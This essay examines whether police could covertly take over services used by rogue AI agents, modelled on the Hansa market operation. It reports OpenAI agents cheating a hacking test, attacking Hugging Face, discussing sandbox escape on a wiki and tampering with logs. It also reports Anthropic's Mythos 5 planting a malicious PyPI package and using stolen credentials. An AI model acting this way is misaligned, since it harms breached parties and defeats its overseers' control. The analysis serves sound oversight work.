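Over six days in July, about 700 agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that the company had not approved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). These figures come from an investigation by the research institute METR (2026), which mostly covered 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,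 reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents took less than four hours to develop a universal way of cheating on the hacking test OpenAI had set them.

OpenAI's agents had also been using DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers, to exchange test answers and advice on getting around restrictions. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names.

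In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents with no hacking assignment had tried to break into three data providers when they could not get ordinary statistics by normal means. They linked two of the attempts to OpenAI's agents and saw no sign that any of the three had succeeded. But Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* that Australia then disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public government information.

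In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. All four happened during security tests that required the models to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but an outside company had misconfigured the tests and left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each.

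In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic called this reasoning biased and judged the model reckless. It found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide their actions and no goals beyond the assigned task.

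Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it access.

None of these agents is known to have escaped its developer's control for good. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, classes full escape as hypothetical, unlike breaking into other systems and breaking out of a test environment, which have both happened. According to a timeline by the blogger Simon Willison, the wiki posts stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down. Police do not need to run a service secretly if the developer can switch off its agents. Even the cryptomining agent probably had a person behind it who hoped to collect the money.

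### Proposals for stopping an AI that copies itself

According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that copy themselves and secure their own computing power after a full escape could keep running once their task had ended, and no single party could shut them down everywhere at once.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes finding the physical machines that a rogue AI runs on and switching them off. This is fairly simple if all the copies are in data centres, but if they have spread to personal computers, finding them could be "effectively impossible".

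More drastic options would harm everyone else too. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which destroys electronics over a wide area, and a shutdown of the global internet. It also considers specialised AI tools that could counter the rogue system.

In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the American research organisation RAND, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Before they could shape an international response, they needed above all to know who was behind the attack.

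A covert takeover would be a much smaller measure than any of these. It could help investigators find the machines or trace an attack to its source, but only for agents that used the service.

### Taking the operator's place

Impersonating the administrators would be easier than on Hansa if the service is automated. A program usually rents a computer or queries a model through an API, a fixed set of commands for using a service. If it sends a valid command from an account with money in it, the service carries out the command without any contact with the staff. Police would not have to imitate an administrator's writing style for the agents, but they would still have to deceive or recruit the company's employees and deal with its human customers.

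But agents can notice changes that malware would ignore. On 19 June agents on DseWiki worked out that a moderator was deleting their pages and began making backup copies. Agents might react similarly if police altered a service as heavily as the Dutch altered Hansa.

Mythos 5's mistake about the simulation is only weak evidence that agents are easy to deceive. The mistake gave the model a reason to continue its task, but recognising a police trap could give an agent a reason to stop, so the same bias might not help the police.

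The bigger difference is that most services AI agents use are lawful. German police could arrest Hansa's administrators because running a drug market is a crime, but police would have no grounds for removing the owners of an ordinary cloud company. The closest match to Hansa would be a criminal service that agents already use, such as a seller of access to stolen computers or hijacked models.

### Recording traffic

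Recording traffic would probably be the most useful part of the Hansa method, because an agent has to use a service repeatedly to keep working.

| Service | What its records could reveal | Nearest equivalent on Hansa |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computers | The machines on which copies run and the accounts that rent them | Vendors' internet addresses |
| Access to models | The agent's requests and the results it gets back | Messages between users |
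| Payments | Who funds the agent and whom it pays | Bitcoin payout addresses |
| Message boards | What the agents are working on and roughly how many there are | Listings and reviews |
| Work platforms | The people it hires and the jobs it gives them | Buyers' delivery addresses |

Researchers have learned a lot from records that websites kept for other reasons. Cable and colleagues used reports from urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for security threats, and found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. The clearer evidence begins on 6 March 2026, two months before the other known incidents. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University had recorded agents' searches for FBI crime data, along with one user's access key.

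Cloud companies could go further and look up which customer had rented a machine, which outsiders reading a website's records cannot do.

Public records can also be incomplete or wrong. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) found in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that some records had been erased or were inaccessible, so they could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data. Greenblatt reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs. Police running a service could keep their own copies of its records out of the agents' reach, which outside researchers cannot do.

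Police would also struggle to read everything. Agents made about 13,000 edits to DseWiki in the week after 16 June, or nearly 1,900 a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 155 hours a day, enough to occupy 19 officers working eight-hour shifts. Police would therefore need software, probably including AI, to decide which records a person should see.

### Identifying the agents and the people behind them

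On Hansa, police wanted people's names so they could arrest them. With an uncontrolled AI agent, the location of the machine it runs on might be enough, because the aim would be to switch the agent off.

A marked file could help police find the machine an AI agent runs on, much as the Excel file exposed Hansa's vendors. Researchers have already used marked content to identify programs that collect web pages for AI companies (Seiden, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*). But if the agent had hijacked someone else's computer, that computer's address would lead police to a victim, and they would need to stop the agent without destroying the victim's data.

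It is harder to tell who launched an agent. Roughly half the DseWiki accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name. Cable and colleagues also relied on shared targets, tactics and timing. A second study, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), examined requests that agents had sent through a Portuguese web archive. More than 10,000 requests to a US education website carried a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of these matched a known test question. The researchers were less certain about similar requests to Canada's national archive and did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

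Volunteers have the same difficulty. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that a group called Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, mostly without learning which company ran the agents. A covert takeover of one website would not have revealed this, because the information was probably in the records of cloud companies and AI developers.

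If nobody controls the agent, police could arrest only the people who help it. Someone who rents computers for it or lends it a bank account might know what it is, or might think they are doing an ordinary online job. Police would have to find out which before treating them as suspects.

### Closing rival services

When AlphaBay closed, its users had few large markets to choose from, but agents looking for a message board have far more choice. They have used wikis and text-sharing sites, including a chemistry wiki made by a high school teacher, and police cannot close every website that lets visitors post text.

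Computing power and access to powerful models come from fewer suppliers. If lawful suppliers checked their customers' identities more strictly, some agents might move to one that seemed less scrupulous but was secretly run by police. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes requiring such checks for customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Cloud companies would also have to keep usage logs and report suspicious activity.

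The checks might be useful even without a takeover, since an agent cannot copy itself to a machine it cannot rent. But the proposal covers only customers above a threshold, and running an agent may take much less computing power than training a new model. Agents could also bypass the suppliers by hijacking exposed models, as in the cryptomining case.

### Announcing the operation

Dutch police announced the Hansa takeover to make users distrust other markets, but the results were mixed. This tactic would probably work even less well on AI agents, because an agent that needs a computer cannot stop using computers, and one with no lasting memory may not know about an operation that ended a week earlier.

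An announcement could still affect agents that search the news, and it could warn copies the police had missed. Police would therefore have to shut down as many copies as possible before the announcement, just as they cut off Emotet's operators before announcing that operation.

Human helpers might take the warning more seriously, because they can go to prison. But the warning would also reach lawful customers. If police had secretly run an ordinary cloud company, the loss of trust would hurt businesses that had done nothing wrong.

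### Why a good test would still flag mostly innocent customers

Almost every order on Hansa was evidence of a crime, so police could find suspects in the order records. But renting a computer is legal, so police running a cloud company would need a test to tell uncontrolled agents from other customers.

Suppose the company has 1,000 customers, of whom 12 are uncontrolled agents. The test catches 95 percent of the agents and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other customers, rates invented for this example. It then flags 12 × 0.95 = 11.4 agents and 988 × 0.02 = 19.8 other customers, so a flagged customer has only a 37 percent chance (11.4 / 31.2) of being an uncontrolled agent.

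The result depends heavily on how common the agents are, even if the test stays the same.

| Uncontrolled agents among customers | Agents flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Share of flagged customers that are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 of 1,000 | 114 | 18 | 87% |
| 12 of 1,000 | 11 | 20 | 37% |
| 12 of 10,000 | 11 | 200 | 5% |
| 12 of 100,000 | 11 | 2,000 | 0.6% |

A takeover therefore makes more sense at a small criminal service that many agents use than at a large lawful company.

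Police could give flagged customers a second test. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 11 agents and fewer than one innocent customer would remain flagged. But the errors would probably overlap, because a business that runs its own AI agents day and night may resemble an uncontrolled agent on every test, even though its owner can switch the agents off at any time.

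Such lawful agents are becoming more common. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports that traffic from AI agents grew sharply in 2025, though it was still a tiny share of the total. Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now* describes Moltbook as a Reddit-style social network for agents, where people can watch them talk to each other. Police who found an agent on such a site would still have to establish whether anyone controlled it.

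Anthropic's search for incidents like its own gives an idea of the work involved. The company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and the first stage picked out 9.2 million, or 1.9 percent, for signs of internet access. Such access is often legitimate, but Claude still had to review these transcripts. The search found the four incidents already known and no others of similar or worse severity. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four.

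### Shutting the copies down together

If there is nobody to arrest, the main benefit of a takeover might be a list of the machines where the copies run. Police could give the list to hosting companies and ask them to switch off all the machines at the same time.

Events on DseWiki suggest why timing matters. A moderator cleaned up agents' posts on 2 June, but two weeks later there were far more. Deleting pages one at a time led agents to make backups. The activity stopped only when OpenAI apparently shut down the agents, and there was still another short burst of edits, on a different topic, in early July.

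An incomplete map may not be enough, because even one missed agent might be able to make new copies. If the test in the example catches each of the 12 agents with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others, the chance of catching all of them is 54 percent (0.95^12). With 50 agents, it falls to about 8 percent.

This was less of a problem with Hansa. If police missed one vendor, he could go on selling drugs, but he could not undo the arrests of the others.

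Police could lower the test's threshold to miss fewer agents, but they would then flag more innocent customers. Switching off a flagged machine could also do serious harm if it belonged to a hospital. Some copies might run on machines in countries whose authorities refused to help or took weeks to answer.

### Who could authorise a takeover

Dutch prosecutors authorised the Hansa operation under a law on infiltrating groups of suspected criminals. They could probably use the same law against people who knowingly sell stolen computing power, even if some customers were AI agents, because the suspects would be the operators, as in the Hansa case.

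The power to infiltrate a criminal group fits poorly if the only suspect is an AI agent, because a prosecutor cannot charge software with a crime. If the company running the service is also lawful, there may be no criminal group to infiltrate. Police could ask an investigating judge for permission to intercept particular communications, which would not require replacing the company's management.

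The EU's AI Act gives authorities information rather than control of a service. Nolan reports that Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. Developers can report only the incidents they know about. Article 55 also does not cover what police should do about an agent whose developer has lost control of it or cannot be identified.

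Agents could also run in many countries at once. The Dutch police knew where Hansa's administrators and servers were, so they got help from Germany and Lithuania. Police looking for copies of an agent might not know which governments to ask until they had collected the data, as with Hansa's Excel file.

### The privacy of lawful customers

In the example, 988 of the 1,000 customers have done nothing wrong. Their rented computers might hold medical records, private messages or trade secrets. Recording everything, as the Dutch police did with passwords on Hansa, would be much harder to justify, because opening an account with a cloud company is not suspicious.

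Police could record less by starting with connection times and payment data, then asking a judge for permission to read the contents of a flagged machine. This would still expose some of the 20 innocent customers, but it would spare most of the other 968. A court could also require police to delete those customers' records within days, a limit that the Dutch authorities apparently did not set for Hansa's passwords.

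Connection data may not show whether a person controls an agent. The more police rely on this data, the less accurate their test is likely to be, and the more innocent customers they may have to investigate further.

### The harm done while waiting

Police who left an uncontrolled agent running would be giving it the computing power it needed to make more copies of itself, even if they could argue, as Ras did about Hansa's drug sales, that other suppliers would have served it anyway.

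Suppose police start with 12 agents and watch for 27 days, the length of time they controlled Hansa. If the number of copies doubles every week, there will be about 174 by the end. Police would know more about the agents they had been watching, but they would have many more to find. Waiting might make sense if the copies spread more slowly than police could map them, but nobody can assume this in advance.

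The incidents of 2026 suggest that even a few days could be too long. The longest of Anthropic's test runs lasted about 34 hours, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for six days. Police could reduce the danger by limiting what agents can do on the service, for example by blocking attacks on other systems. But an agent might notice the restriction and leave, so police would have to weigh that risk against the safety of possible victims.

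### Asking the provider to cooperate

A lawful provider can do much of what the Dutch police did on Hansa without police having to take over the service or impersonate anyone. It already holds the records, knows its own systems and can suspend accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company stopped criminals from using Claude and shared what it learned with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

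Providers could also ask more about agents before serving them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a "Know Your Agent" check, modelled on banks' identity checks. A company would establish who is legally responsible for an agent, what it can do, which accounts it may use and who can stop it. It would also keep evidence linking the agent's actions to someone's instructions. An agent that nobody controls should fail such a check, and police could question anyone who had vouched for it.

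A cloud company could at first cooperate without telling its customers, preserving its logs and preparing a shutdown, under a court order if necessary. This would give police the few days of secrecy they needed while the company's own staff kept running the service.

Companies may have reasons to keep quiet, which weakens this approach. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. According to Nolan, unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them not to talk. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, and a spokesperson told Reuters that the company had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. Reporting duties and outside inspections could address this problem more directly than having police secretly run the company.

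A covert takeover would be easier to defend if the operators were criminals who would warn their customers or destroy the records when police contacted them. The service would also need many uncontrolled agents and few lawful customers, and police would have to be able to prevent serious harm while they watched. No known service used by AI agents has been shown to meet all these conditions.
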